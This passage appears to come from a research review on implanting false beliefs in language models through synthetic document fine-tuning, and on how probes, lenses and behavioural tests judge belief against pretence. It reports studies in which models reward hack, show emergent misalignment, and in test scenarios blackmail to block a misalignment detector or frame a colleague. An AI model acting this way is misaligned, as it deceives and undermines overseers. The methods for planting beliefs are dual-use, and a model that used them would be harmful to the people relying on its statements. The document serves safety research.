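Grouping claims into classes can also make the pattern look neater than it is. The after-cutoff class is defined by date, but its five claims also happened to be plausible. They may have succeeded partly because the model's original training data didn't cover the events and partly because the claims were plausible.

A claim can be both recent and absurd. Sutradhar and Roger had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 10,280 false claims in 31 fields, divided evenly among the same four classes. One of the after-cutoff claims is that physicists at CERN discovered a "chrono force" in March 2026 that acts only on particles moving at more than 90 per cent of the speed of light. No text from before the cutoff could report such a discovery, but a model that knows some physics has good reason to doubt it. The claim is therefore more like the inverse-cube law than the failed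 uprising in Syria, even though its date puts it in the same class as the uprising.

Their larger collection could allow a much better test of plausibility than 24 claims can, but they compared their models with ordinary SDF on only 25 claims. They also report that most egregious claims are hard to implant, this time mainly in Qwen3-8B. This confirmation is only partly independent, because Roger was also an author of the April study and the class labels again depended on judgement.

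A model's lack of information about an event makes a claim about it easier to implant with SDF, but doesn't help with every method. Sutradhar and Roger's prompt-based method was weak on claims about events after the model's training cutoff. They think this is because the model has no other information about the event, so it attributes the claim to the prompt.

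## What the model's internal activations show

The challenges described so far test a belief by what the model writes. A model could write the false answer while still representing it internally as false. Researchers have looked for signs of this in the model's activations, the numbers that each layer passes to the next as the model processes text. A simple test of these activations classifies most SDF claims as true. A stricter test can still distinguish most implanted falsehoods from genuine knowledge, but that doesn't prove that the model disbelieves them.

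### Training a probe for truth

In Llama 3.3 70B, every layer produces 8,192 numbers for every token. True and false statements tend to produce different patterns in the middle layers, and a linear probe makes use of this. Researchers run statements of known truth through the model, record the list of numbers $a$ at the last token of each, and fit a set of weights $w$ and an offset $b$ so that

$$P(\text{true}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot a+b)}}$$

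is close to 1 for true statements and close to 0 for false ones. The language model itself stays as it was.

Slocum and colleagues fitted their probe on 200 statements from DBpedia14, a dataset that sorts real people, places and organisations into 14 categories. For example, it is true that one entry, a former Colombian airline, is a company, and false that it is an artist. They took the activations from layer 35 of the model's 80 layers and checked that the probe also worked on other collections of simple statements.

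The researchers then applied the probe to the multiple-choice questions about each implanted claim. For gravity, they paired the question once with the implanted inverse-cube answer and once with the reference inverse-square answer. They counted a success for the implanted claim only when the probe classified the implanted answer as true and the reference answer as false. A probe that labeled answers at random would meet this criterion a quarter of the time, and one that labeled every answer true would never meet it.

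In most subject areas, the probe often classified the false statement as true and the true statement as false after SDF, except for the most egregious claims. If the model had only learned to recite the false answer while its activations still tracked the truth, the probe should have classified both statements correctly.

But the prompted model also produced high rates, even though it drops its claim under light pressure. An ordinary probe therefore can't be measuring how firmly a model holds a claim. It may detect what the model treats as true in the current conversation. When Slocum and colleagues added the warning about false training to the system prompt, the probe's readings fell more in the prompted model than in the SDF model. The prompted model's written answers had also shifted more.

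The probe favoured the implanted claims only moderately when statements were written as ordinary chat exchanges. It also favoured them fairly often in the unmodified Llama, so it probably works less well on chat text.

Fine-tuning can also shift the activations, so that a probe fitted on the original model gives wrong readings on the new one. Slocum and colleagues avoided this by fitting their probe on the edited model. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) instead describes keeping the probe fixed and measuring its drift in each fine-tuned model.

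A verdict of true or false also hides differences of degree. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) uses a finer measure, the margin by which a probe's scores for the true version of a fact exceed its scores for the false version:

$$\text{surviving belief} = \frac{\bar{s}_{\text{true}} - \bar{s}_{\text{false}}}{\sigma_{\text{control}}}$$

Here $\bar{s}$ is an average probe score, and $\sigma_{\text{control}}$ is the spread of scores on unrelated text, which makes the margins comparable between facts. The researchers trained Qwen3.6-27B to assert various false facts. All the resulting models did so, but the margin differed between facts, and models with a larger margin showed more misaligned behaviour. So a probe can find differences between models that give the same false answers.

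### A probe trained to catch implanted claims

The ordinary probe is trained only on everyday truths and falsehoods, so it could miss some other pattern in the activations that sets implanted falsehoods apart. Slocum and colleagues designed an adversarial probe to search for such a pattern.

The researchers implanted 20 false claims and 20 true ones in a single Llama 3.1 8B, a smaller model that they chose to save computing time. They trained it on 40,000 synthetic documents for each claim, 1.6 million in all. They then added 20 subjects that they had not trained it on, for a total of 60. They fitted a probe on correctly labelled statements about 59 of the subjects, tested it on the one left out, and repeated this until they had tested every subject.

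The true implants keep a probe from doing well just by detecting that the model had recently learned a claim from synthetic documents. A probe that used this shortcut would misclassify 20 true claims.

The adversarial probe picked out most of the implanted falsehoods. It missed all the after-cutoff claims and three of the five before-cutoff ones.

As in the earlier tests, the after-cutoff result is weak evidence because the model had no true account to recover. The three before-cutoff claims are better evidence, but one of them is the supposed extinction of Jedek, a language spoken in Malaysia, and a model with 8 billion parameters may have learned very little about Jedek.

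The researchers also fitted the probe without the true implants, which let it use any sign of synthetic training. It then identified more of the before-cutoff claims as false, but it still often classified two of them, and all the after-cutoff claims, as true. SDF evidently leaves traces that are unrelated to whether a claim is true.

### Why a detectable difference need not mean disbelief

Slocum and colleagues caution that the adversarial result doesn't prove the model knows the claims are false. A probe will use any difference that helps it sort the statements, including differences unrelated to truth. The training documents overuse words expressing surprise, for example, which also helped models name the implanted claim when asked about surprising beliefs. A model could associate a claim with surprise and still believe it, just as people can believe that an octopus has three hearts and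 remember finding it surprising.

To see what the probe was using, the researchers broke its direction down with a sparse autoencoder, which splits activations into features that each respond to a recognisable kind of text. They inspected the 20 features that contributed most.

| Text that activates the feature | Pushes the probe towards | Possible meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Conspiracy theories, false geography and history | False | The model represents the claim as untrue |
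| Impossible "what if" scenarios | False | The model represents the claim as hypothetical |
| Normal, typical or cautious choices | True | The documents presented the claim as surprising |
| Labels such as "true" and "false" | True | The probe's task is to classify statements |

It is difficult to explain these mixed results with a single interpretation. The first row seems to reflect a real representation of falsehood. The second row could mean that the model stores some implanted claims much as it stores imaginary situations. The third row fits the explanation based on surprise.

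That explanation is incomplete, however, because the documents for the true implants came from the same pipeline and may express just as much surprise. If they do, surprise couldn't have helped the probe separate true implants from false ones. The published word counts compare synthetic documents with web text, but don't separate documents about true claims from documents about false ones. Counting those separately would be easy and would show how much the extra surprise explains.

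Other traces may come from the narrowness of the training. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) reports that comparing a model's activations before and after such training can reveal what the training was about. It covers models trained on five of the same false claims, including the ones about Kansas and Relyvrio. Training a model on thousands of *accurate* documents about one drug could leave a similar trace.

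Traces of implantation in a model's activations can matter to someone who relies on the implanted belief, even if the model believes the claim. Slocum and colleagues point out that a sufficiently intelligent model that knew about synthetic document fine-tuning (SDF) might notice these traces and infer that the associated claims could be false.

### Side effects on truth in smaller models

In a separate study posted on the forum LessWrong, a researcher tested whether a false claim changes how a model represents other statements. The researcher used two Llama 3 models, with 3 and 8 billion parameters, and three false claims from the April 2025 study: the cake-baking instructions, the new dwarf planet, and arithmetic that varies by place.

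The probe was simpler than logistic regression. Its direction is the average activation for true statements minus the average for false ones:

$$w = \mu_{\text{true}} - \mu_{\text{false}}$$

After each round of fine-tuning, the researcher used the probe to score 40 plain statements, some true (the Great Wall of China is in China) and some false (Shakespeare wrote *The Hunger Games*). The gap between the average scores of the true and false statements shows how well the probe can separate them, with 1 being perfect.

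| Fine-tuning data | Gap in the 3B model | Gap in the 8B model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Cake claim, 40,000 documents | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| Dwarf planet claim, 60,000 documents | 0.79 | 0.73 |
| Arithmetic claim, 80,000 documents | 0.78 | 0.67 |
| Factually neutral dialogues | Not tested | 0.88 |
| Truthful assistant conversations | Not tested | 0.89 |
| Mathematics problems | Not tested | 0.75 |

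Fine-tuning on each false claim made true and false statements harder to separate in the model's activations, even with a new probe fitted to the fine-tuned model. The researcher concluded that false material in particular has this effect, because two of the control datasets left the gap between true and false statements unchanged.

Training on mathematics data weakens that conclusion, because it narrowed the gap by 0.13 in the 8B model, nearly as much as the 0.15 average for the false claims. The researcher attributed this to the change of subject matter, but the same explanation could apply to synthetic documents about cakes or dwarf planets. The amount of training may also matter, since the gap in the 8B model narrowed further as the number of documents rose. True documents about the same subjects would be a better control than mathematics data.

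The study also tested whether a belief's prior, meaning its probe score before fine-tuning, affects how well it resists change. Beliefs with priors near 0 or 1 moved most, with low scores tending to rise and high ones to fall. For statements that the false claim would make more likely, the rank correlation between the prior and the change in score averaged −0.67, where −1 would mean that a lower prior always went with a larger rise. For the negations of those statements, it was −0.39. Unrelated statements showed no clear trend.

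This is compatible with the finding that implausible claims are harder to implant, because the two results concern different things. The correlations cover beliefs related to the implanted claim, such as, in the dwarf planet case, the belief that schools had updated their science curricula. They also measure how far a score moved during training, whereas the robustness tests measure whether a belief survives a challenge afterwards. A claim's score can rise a long way from a very low starting point and the claim can still end up weakly held.

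In the 8B model, the probe's score for the cake claim rose from 0.09 to 0.47, still slightly below the midpoint. The arithmetic claim rose from 0.40 to 0.94. The dwarf planet claim started at 0.85, so the probe scored it as probably true before any training, although Wang and colleagues had classed it as egregious.

### Words that surface in the middle layers

A truth probe needs labelled examples and may learn their quirks. In November 2026, Sutradhar and Roger instead translated the activations of Qwen3-8B into words and counted how often words for falsehood appeared.

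Their tool, the Jacobian lens, estimates how an activation in a middle layer would affect the model's final output. For an activation $h_l$ at layer $l$, it applies a fitted matrix $J_l$ that carries the activation into the form the last layer uses:

$$h_l \;\rightarrow\; J_l h_l \;\rightarrow\; \text{ranked list of words}$$

The model's own output machinery then converts the result into a ranking of its vocabulary. The researchers counted how many of the top ten tokens were on a list of 15 English terms, such as "false", "wrong" and "mistaken", and 35 Chinese terms. They included Chinese because Qwen's activations often translate into it. They averaged the counts over layers 16 to 28 of the model's 36.

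One version of the test put a claim in a special part of the prompt and took the reading just after the model had read the claim, before it wrote anything.

| Model | Claim it has just read | Average number of falsehood words in the top ten |
|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen3-8B | A true claim | 0.007 |
| Original Qwen3-8B | A false claim | 0.534 |
| SDF model | The false claim it was trained on | 0.006 |
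| SDF model | A false claim implanted in a different model | 0.324 |

An SDF model therefore registers other false claims as false, but not the implanted one, which produces no more falsehood words than a true claim does in the original model. The last row is a control. If fine-tuning had disrupted this signal in general, or made the lens useless, the model would not have reacted to other falsehoods either.

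The reaction to other falsehoods was still weaker than in the original model. Like the narrower gaps in the Llama study, this may mean that SDF somewhat weakens a model's general ability to tell true from false. The researchers fitted the lens on the original model, so part of the drop could also come from the lens fitting the fine-tuned models less well.

The lens shows no sign of disbelief, even though the adversarial probe can often tell the claims apart. These results are compatible because the probe can detect any pattern that separates the claims, whereas the lens counts words that the model is, roughly speaking, disposed to produce. If the difference the probe detects has to do with surprise or synthetic text, it needn't make the model disposed to produce the word "false".

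The same property limits what the lens can show. Thousands of documents have trained the model to follow the implanted claim with supporting details. Words for those details could push falsehood words out of the top ten even if the model represents the claim as false elsewhere. The averages also combine many claims, so they don't show whether falsehood words appear more often for egregious ones.

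Sutradhar and Roger checked the lens against behaviour in models trained to accept claims from the prompt. They compared each claim's falsehood count with how often the model kept to the claim after two rebuttals. Before reinforcement learning, the two were unrelated (correlation 0.03). After it, the models kept to claims with higher counts less often (correlation −0.37). The count seems to give some indication of how firmly a model holds a claim, but not a reliable one.

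### Roger's proposed test

Fabien Roger proposed the stricter test mentioned in connection with the Kulveit dispute. A model practises on 50 of its 100 implanted claims and must then pick out the other 50. If the implanted claims were indistinguishable from the rest of its knowledge, practising on the first 50 would not help with the others. If each remaining claim were shown next to its true counterpart, a model that guessed would choose correctly about 25 times, and would get 32 or more right only about 3 per cent of the time.

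This test is harder to pass than questioning, because a model asked which of its beliefs are false may not be used to searching for them. Roger argues that a small amount of training on the first 50 claims is very effective at making a model try to find them.

The idea comes from research on unlearning, which aims to remove dangerous knowledge from a model. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, made models such as Llama 3 8B appear to forget a set of facts, retrained them on four fifths of those facts, and tested them on the rest. The facts were independent. For example, knowing the date of one event doesn't reveal whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. A model that recovered the facts left out of retraining must therefore have kept them in its weights.

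The recovery rate compares the accuracy of the unlearned model with that of the original model after the same retraining:

$$\text{recovery rate} = \frac{\text{accuracy of the unlearned model on the untaught facts}}{\text{accuracy of the original model on the untaught facts}}$$

It was at least 88 per cent for every method, including one that trained the model on wrong answers. Teaching the model falsehoods had mostly hidden its knowledge of the truth without removing it. The wrong-answer method was much cruder than synthetic document fine-tuning, since it trained the model on each incorrect option in turn instead of a single coherent story.

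One of the datasets consisted of invented birthdays that the researchers had taught the model by fine-tuning. In a correction to *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights*, a 2024 post about the research, Roger reported that this dataset had contained duplicate names. With the error fixed, retraining could no longer recover the birthdays. Facts from pretraining may therefore be harder to remove than facts added later. An SDF claim usually has to displace a truth learned in pretraining, which should make Roger's test harder to pass.

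Retraining can also reveal information that probes miss. Deeb and Roger noted that probes performed poorly on models treated with one unlearning method, even though people could still extract the supposedly forgotten knowledge by bypassing the models' safeguards. A linear probe reads a model's existing activations, while retraining can change how the model produces them.

No published study appears to have run Roger's test in full on SDF models, though a reply to Roger's proposal mentioned work under way towards a similar standard. The closest published result is the adversarial probe in the October study. Like Roger's test, it is trained on some implanted claims and tested on another, but it is a much weaker tool than retraining the whole model. The probe still picked out most of the implanted falsehoods, so those claims would almost certainly fail Roger's test too.

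The result is harder to predict for the after-cutoff claims and the three before-cutoff claims that the probe missed. A failure would also need careful interpretation, because retraining, like a probe, can exploit words of surprise or other traces of synthetic text. Including implanted true claims among the true ones, as Slocum and colleagues did, would at least keep the model from simply treating recently learned claims as false.

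## Whether the tests can tell belief from pretence

A model may assert a false claim because it believes the claim or because it is playing along. Ordinary questions can't distinguish the two, because in both cases the model would give the wrong result of the Kansas vote and the judge would count the answer as belief. Questions asked under pressure distinguish them better, although much depends on the wording of the pressure. Tests in which a false answer would hurt someone have given mixed results.

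### A model told to pretend

In the AI Alignment Forum post *How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief in your LLM?*, Lucassen (2025) repeated part of the April study with a new claim, that honey spoils quickly because it contains so much sugar. In fact, the sugar helps honey keep. Lucassen trained Llama 3.3 70B on 10,000 documents, with three passes over them, and used the April study's four tests: open-ended questions, the side-by-side comparison and two kinds of multiple-choice question, one of which left out the true answer. The unmodified model almost never gave the false answer.

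Lucassen then tried to match the fine-tuned model by prompting alone. Stating the honey claim in the system prompt worked well only on the multiple-choice questions that left out the true answer. Ten examples, each pairing a false statement with an answer that agreed with it, helped somewhat when the statements were common misconceptions. When the statements were blatantly false, such as that the Pacific is smaller than Lake Superior, the prompted model outscored the fine-tuned one on all four tests.

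Lucassen concluded that the blatant examples were acting as a hint to pretend, and replaced them with the explicit instruction "Pretend that the following false fact is true". The model then scored 100 per cent on all four tests. Lucassen also combined the instruction with two of the April study's challenges, the warning about false fine-tuning and a statement of the true fact, and the model scored nearly 100 per cent with one and 100 per cent with the other.

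A model with this instruction has no need to believe the claim, since the instruction itself calls the claim false. How far a passed test favours belief over pretence depends on a ratio:

$$\frac{P(\text{pass} \mid \text{the model believes the claim})}{P(\text{pass} \mid \text{the model is pretending})}$$

If a pretending model always passes a test, a believing model can't pass it more often, so a pass is no evidence of belief over pretence. It does rule out a model that simply reports the truth.

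Lucassen considered the objection that a test can be good even if someone can fake its result. A pregnancy test, for example, can come out positive if someone adds hormones to the sample. Similarly, the tests could still work on SDF models, because nobody tells these models to pretend and models usually answer a plain question according to what they believe. Lucassen accepted this for measuring beliefs that models already have. The danger is greater when researchers use the tests to improve a method of implanting beliefs, because they may end up choosing a version that makes the model pretend.

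In the October study, Slocum and colleagues chose the prompted model's prompt for its side-by-side score, but the claims the model stated then gave way under most kinds of pressure. They also refined SDF by trial and error, so there is some risk that its high scores on direct questions overstate belief too.

### The same instruction under scrutiny

Slocum and colleagues also tested pretending, by giving an unmodified model the false universe context and telling it to pretend that the context was true. The model scored well on open-ended and multiple-choice questions, as Lucassen's had, but did poorly when it was also told to scrutinise its own reasoning. SDF models lose little under such instructions, except on some egregious claims, and the researchers concluded that these models are not simply pretending.

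| | Lucassen | Slocum and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What the model pretends is true | One sentence about honey | A universe context of several paragraphs |
| Score on ordinary questions | 100 per cent | High |
| What the added challenge does | Warns of false fine-tuning, or states the truth | Tells the model to scrutinise its reasoning |
| Score after the challenge | 100 per cent or nearly so | Much lower |

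The difference probably comes from what the added instructions asked for. Neither of Lucassen's challenges told the model to stop pretending. One stated the true fact, which adds little when the model has already read that the claim is false. The other warned about fine-tuning, which has no bearing on a pretence that the prompt asked for. The October study's standard warning asks for what the model "actually" believes, so a model that obeys it has to drop the pretence. The two experiments also used different claims, so only a test of both studies' challenges on the same claims could confirm this explanation.

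If the explanation is right, the drop shows that a pretending model will stop when told to. That doesn't fully answer Lucassen's worry about SDF. An SDF model isn't prompted to pretend, so if it learned to pretend in training, it might continue regardless of the prompt.

One reason to doubt that SDF works this way is that an instruction to pretend during training kept claims out of the model's later answers. Another is that a part learned through fine-tuning can also give way under pressure. *When role-playing, do models believe what they say* (2026) reports on Llama and Qwen models that played historical figures such as Charles Darwin. In one published exchange, a model fine-tuned to play Darwin asserted something that people of Darwin's time believed, and largely withdrew it when challenged.

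Challenging a model doesn't reliably distinguish belief from pretence, however. The researchers induced the role in four ways, and the more deeply a method instilled it, the more often the models defended the beliefs of the period. They almost never defended other false statements on the same topics, so they weren't just resisting every challenge. A model that keeps defending a claim might therefore believe it or be playing a well-learned role.

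### Edited models

The edited model offers a different check because it has no instruction to drop. The change is in its weights, as it is after SDF. Slocum and colleagues found that their edited models failed under scrutiny, so not every change to the weights is enough to make a claim resist pressure.

This comparison is weaker than it looks, because the edits often failed to implant the false beliefs. AlphaEdit changes the link between a subject and an object, for example by linking the best temperature for baking a cake to 450°F instead of 350°F. To implant a whole universe context, the researchers had to break it into single-sentence facts and rewrite each one in this form.

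The rewriting caused a problem the researchers could not solve. A short sentence such as "The amendment passed by 52%–48%" doesn't identify the amendment, so the model can't connect this edit with the others. A longer sentence identifies it but makes the edit less precise. AlphaEdit locates the subject by the activations at its last token, which also carry information about all the words before it. In a long sentence, the edit therefore attaches the new object to this mixture rather than to the subject alone.

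Making many more rewrites of each fact did not consistently improve the results. The edited models often adopted one part of a false claim without the rest. When such a model returns to the truth, it may never have believed the claim or pretended to. The comparison does show that storing a false claim in the weights isn't enough to make it hold up under scrutiny, but it can't show how well the tests detect pretence.

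### Using harm as a test

A pretence should be harder to keep up when it would hurt someone. Developers train chat models to avoid causing harm, so a model that knows a claim is false has a reason to drop it when a user is about to act on it, while a model that believes the claim has no such reason. A harm test assumes that the model wants to avoid harm, and infers its belief from what it does. This is also a common way of working out what people believe. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* explains that beliefs and desires together lead to actions, so anyone who knows two of the three can often infer the third.

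Slocum and colleagues put models in situations where the false answer would do real harm. For subtle and before-cutoff claims, the model told to pretend gave the false answer much less often than the SDF models did. This is in one respect better evidence than the scrutiny result, because the model had a reason to tell the truth without being told to stop pretending or to examine its beliefs.

Lucassen's version gave a different result. It implanted the claim that bleach is an effective sports drink because it replaces electrolytes lost in sweat. Drinking bleach actually causes chemical burns. Lucassen again trained Llama 3.3 70B with three passes over 10,000 documents, this time written with the help of a Qwen model. The test questions came from imaginary users who clearly meant to drink undiluted bleach. The danger had to be obvious because Llama would play along with the claim if the bleach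 was diluted or the user's plan was vague.

Lucassen expected the fine-tuned model to score high and the others to score low, but every model scored low. The one told to pretend scored highest, at 20 per cent. Lucassen doubted that low scores were inevitable on such a test, because Llama readily recommends Gatorade, which it believes is a sports drink. Lucassen took the result as some evidence that SDF doesn't instil real beliefs, but thought it more likely that the model had received too little training.

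The amount of training was small for such an implausible claim. It made three passes over 10,000 documents, or 30,000 document readings, while the strongest training of Llama in the April study made four passes over 40,000, or 160,000 readings. Using fewer distinct documents also weakens the implanted belief most when the claim is egregious.

A commenter on the post suggested that the documents were at fault. They pointed out that the bleach model had also scored very low on open-ended questions and the side-by-side comparison, so it seemed not to have learned the claim well. Qwen might have written documents that never stated the claim clearly, or that stated it and later called it false. In both main studies, such inconsistencies weakened the implanted beliefs. If the commenter was right, the experiment tested a model that hardly believed the claim, so its result is weak evidence about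 SDF.

The commenter proposed either filtering the documents or choosing a claim that is harmless by itself and dangerous only in combination with something else. The example was to teach a model that uranium is lighter than air, then ask whether it is safe to jump off a building on a uranium surfboard. Such a claim would be easier to write about, and it would also make a refusal easier to interpret. Models differ in whether they assess the danger of a request or merely react to familiar signs of danger. A model could refuse to recommend drinking bleach because bleach is such a familiar sign, whatever it believed about electrolytes.

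Another experiment fits the idea that harm discourages a model from playing a part. *To what extent is Qwen3-32B predicting its persona* used SDF to teach Qwen3-32B that "Qwen3" believes a certain claim *even though the claim is false*. The model then acted to a moderate extent as if the claim were true when doing so was harmless, but much less when it would harm the user. When the same information was in the prompt instead, the model did not adopt the claim at all.

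This result supports the harm test, but it also strengthens Lucassen's original worry. SDF led a model to act on a claim that the training had presented as false, apparently because the model had learned that Qwen3 behaves this way. Ordinary SDF documents don't describe the model's own beliefs, so they needn't work the same way. Still, the experiment shows that SDF can make a model act in some ways as if it believed a claim, even when the training doesn't present the claim as true.

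A model can also keep playing a role when doing so causes harm. Lucassen gave DeepSeek's R1 a prompt, taken from an earlier experiment, that described Claude and its maker, Anthropic. R1's reasoning switched between the first person and remarks on what Claude would do, and it produced harmful output even when the prompt labelled the setting as fiction. The harm test depends on a model having a fixed desire to avoid harm in every role, and R1, at least, did not have one. If an SDF model keeps to its claim when this harms a user, pretence is therefore less likely but still possible.

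### Training a model to believe its prompt

The difference between belief and pretence matters most for the method Sutradhar and Roger call prompt-conditioned SDF, which trains one model to accept whatever claim its prompt contains. They want to avoid training a new model for every claim, so they test the model on claims it has not seen in training.

Their measure of belief tries to exclude open compliance by counting an answer only if it follows the claim and never mentions the prompt as the source, either in the reply or in the reasoning before it. In one set of tests, the original Qwen3-8B followed the claim in 30 per cent of its answers, but did so without citing the prompt in only 8 per cent.

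On simple questions about new claims, this score rose from 0.09 for the original model to 0.65 after training on 100 claims and 0.86 after training on 10,000. Most of the gain came from the first 100 claims, and each further tenfold increase added about 0.1. The larger runs also used far more text, because each claim had 100 documents. But in a separate experiment with 40 claims, raising the number of documents per claim from 100 to 500 helped only a little, which suggests that the variety of claims mattered.

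The new claims came from the same generator as the training claims, which probably made the test easier. The score was lower on claims from two public datasets, at about 0.16 after training on 100 claims and about 0.6 after 4,000. The model had still learned to do more than recognise one generator's style.

Ordinary SDF models held their claims more often than prompt-conditioned models when rebutted twice. The gap between the methods was clearer here than on simple questions, where prompt conditioning scored 0.86 and looked closer to SDF than it was. In one set of 320 conversations with rebuttals, the prompt-conditioned model held the claim 47 per cent of the time, compared with 0.6 per cent for the original model.

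Ordinary SDF models may defend implanted claims firmly partly because they have become readier to accept inventions in general. The researchers asked models whether various things were real or fictional, including invented ones such as a mineral called orrenite. On average, the original model gave the invented things a 0.008 probability of being real, compared with 0.116 for the prompt-conditioned model and 0.343 for the ordinary SDF models. All of them remained confident that real things were real. The push-back test can't separate a general readiness to accept inventions from belief in the particular claim.

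### When training rewards the score

After the first stage of training, the prompt-conditioned model sometimes introduced a claim with "the provided facts state" before using it. Sutradhar and Roger added a stage of reinforcement learning to stop this. The reward was 1 if the model acted as if the claim were true and never named the prompt as its source, and 0 otherwise. A judge checked both the model's reasoning and its reply.

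The reward is almost the same as the measure of belief, and this makes later scores harder to trust. Let $f$ be the share of answers that follow the claim and $c$ the share of those answers that cite the prompt. Then

$$\text{score} = f\,(1-c)$$

Suppose $f$ is 0.8 and training lowers $c$ from 0.4 to 0.1. The score rises from 0.48 to 0.72, even though the model follows the claim no more often than before. The model may believe the claim more, or it may have learned not to mention where the claim came from. The researchers acknowledge this problem and used different kinds of question for their main measurements, but a habit of not mentioning the prompt could affect those too.

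In their failed attempts, the score was a poor measure of belief. In one, they required at least 200 characters of reasoning, and 17 per cent of the answers that earned the reward did not express genuine belief. In another, with larger training steps, the model almost stopped reasoning and reached a belief rate of 1.0. As with Lucassen's pretending model, this perfect score was not evidence of belief.

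Push-back is a somewhat more independent check, because its judge looks at the model's final conclusion and not at whether it cites the prompt. After reinforcement learning, the model held its claim in 55 per cent of conversations, up from 47. This hints that the training did more than hide the source, but some of the increase could be chance. The reward also favoured acting as if the claim were true, so it could have made the model more persistent without making it more convinced. The researchers therefore examined the model's activations, and found no sign there that it registered the claims as false.

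### Whether implanting a belief makes it known

Researchers who build detectors for deception by AI systems need examples of lies to test them on. A false statement is a lie only if the model believes otherwise, so the researchers want a model whose beliefs they know. SDF seems to offer a way to make such examples, by implanting a belief and then training the model to deny it.

*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* argues that implanting a belief through synthetic document fine-tuning doesn't avoid the problem of telling belief from pretence, because researchers still have to check that the belief took hold, using essentially the same methods they would use for any other belief. They know which belief to look for, but the model may still be role-playing.

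Training the model to deny the belief makes checking harder, because asking about the belief no longer reveals whether the model holds it. Researchers then have to use beliefs that affect behaviour in other ways. For example, a model might conceal its belief about the user's gender but still adapt its advice to that gender. Even then, the model could be playing the part of an assistant that holds the belief.

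The paper also casts doubt on an assumption behind many of these comparisons, that a prompt doesn't change a model's beliefs. Its authors, at Google DeepMind, told Gemini in a system prompt that it was Qwen, a model from another company, and found it very hard to make Gemini give up this identity. Telling Gemini to *pretend* to be Qwen did not have the same effect, so obedience to the system prompt doesn't seem to fully explain the result. The authors think that telling Gemini it was Qwen, a claim that models rated as fairly plausible, may have changed what Gemini believed about itself.

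If they are right, the prompted model in the October study is not a reliable example of pretence, at least for plausible claims. A model told outright to pretend is a better example. The same authors found that when a model was playing a less plausible role, it almost always returned to its real identity once they told it that it could stop role-playing and asked it to describe itself. Researchers could also tell an SDF model that it can stop role-playing before they ask about the implanted claim. A model that was knowingly playing along should then give the true answer, although a role learned deeply enough in training might persist.

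## Whether implanted beliefs guide what the model does

A model that tells users to bake cakes at 450°F should also choose 450°F when it programs an oven. If it doesn't, the training has changed little beyond its answers. Slocum and colleagues tested this by giving Llama 3.3 70B practical tasks in which an implanted claim was indirectly relevant. For the cake claim, these included writing code for a smart oven and building a web page with a sample recipe. The tasks came with tools and realistic requirements, and looked nothing like the training documents.

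The SDF models consistently acted on their implanted claims, except for egregious ones. But prompted models also scored high, even though they gave up the same claims under pressure, so a model can act on a claim it won't defend. In April 2025, Wang and colleagues had already reported a model that acted on a claim it judged false on reflection.

These tasks measure whether a model uses a claim when the work requires it. *Shallow Beliefs*, the September 2026 paper by Jose and Stastny, sets a higher standard, that an implanted belief should also influence what the model learns from later training.

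### A belief meant to prevent misconduct

The implanted belief concerned reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in how a task is scored. For example, a model asked to write a program that passes certain tests might make the program exit before the tests run. Reinforcement learning can teach this by accident, because it reinforces whatever scores well. Models that learn to hack this way can also start to misbehave in unrelated settings, such as by cooperating with malicious users or trying to undermine human oversight. This spread of misbehavior is called emergent misalignment.

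Developers can prevent much of the spread with inoculation prompting, which means adding an instruction during reinforcement learning that says hacking is acceptable in this case. The model still learns to hack, but its behaviour elsewhere stays about as good as before, presumably because it isn't learning to do something it regards as wrong.

The instruction must be present throughout training, so it can't help when the developer doesn't control the training. It can also distort the training, for example by making the model start reward hacking sooner. Jose and Stastny tested whether a belief implanted beforehand could replace the instruction. There was good reason to expect that it could, since the message already worked as a prompt and the October study had found that SDF beliefs behave much like genuine ones. So they used documents to teach Llama 3.3 70B that reward hacking helps developers.

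### What the model said about reward hacking

Before any reinforcement learning, Jose and Stastny ran eleven tests of the belief, most adapted from the October study. The trained model expressed the belief significantly more often than the original Llama in all four areas.

| Area | What the researchers asked for |
|---|---|
| Direct questions | Facts and opinions about reward hacking, and a side-by-side comparison |
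| Generality | Work in which the belief mattered indirectly, such as designing a way to evaluate an autonomous system |
| Robustness | Answers after a warning, a request to find errors, or a debate |
| Its own outputs | A verdict on programs that cheated in the coding tasks |

The scoring was stricter than in the October study, because ambiguous answers counted against the belief instead of dropping out.

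Some of the questions tested for invented facts more than for attitudes toward reward hacking. One was whether a standards body had published a particular standard on testing AI systems for loopholes. In another, a software engineer asked which professional certifications to get. A model could answer both in line with the documents without approving of reward hacking.

Tests of the model's own outputs address this better. The researchers took cheating programs from the reinforcement learning runs, presented them as the model's own answers, and asked questions such as whether its creators would be proud of them. They also presented the programs as another system's work. In both cases, the SDF model judged the programs more favourably than the original Llama did. On average, its judgments were more favourable even than those the original Llama gave when told in its prompt that the only goal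 was to pass the grading script.

### What happened when the model learned to hack

The researchers then trained the models on 103 programming problems whose tests they had deliberately made wrong, so an honest solution would usually fail. The prompt described how to cheat by exiting before the tests ran or by writing the expected answers directly into the program. For comparison, they trained models in a version of the environment with these loopholes closed.

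The researchers measured misalignment by averaging ten scores. Eight came from conversations in which another model played out scenarios designed to draw out bad behaviour. In the ninth test, the model being tested learned that a company was about to install a system that could detect misalignment, and it had information it could use as blackmail to prevent the installation. In the tenth, it worked as a trading assistant and could gain influence by framing a human colleague for breaking the rules.

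The implanted belief did not prevent emergent misalignment. Models that learned to hack without the documents scored between 0.25 and 0.36 across five runs, while those trained on the documents first scored between 0.37 and 0.55 across four. The second group also averaged higher on all ten components.

Nine runs are few, but the two sets of scores don't overlap. If the documents made no difference, every way of dividing the nine runs into groups of four and five would be equally likely, and only one of them puts the four highest scores together:

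$$p = \frac{1}{\binom{9}{4}} = \frac{1}{126} \approx 0.008$$

Part of the gap was there before the models learned to hack. Training on the documents alone raised the score on the blackmail test from about 0 to about 0.9, which adds roughly 0.09 to the ten-part average. Jose and Stastny aren't sure why, but they suggest the model may have taken a negative view of the belief it was being taught. They also note that critics consider this kind of scenario unrealistic. Mixing in far more ordinary web text didn't help.

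Leaving out the blackmail test gives a fairer picture of what the reinforcement learning did.

| Starting model | Later training | Score before | Score after | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Llama | Learned to hack | 0.265 | 0.298 | 0.033 |
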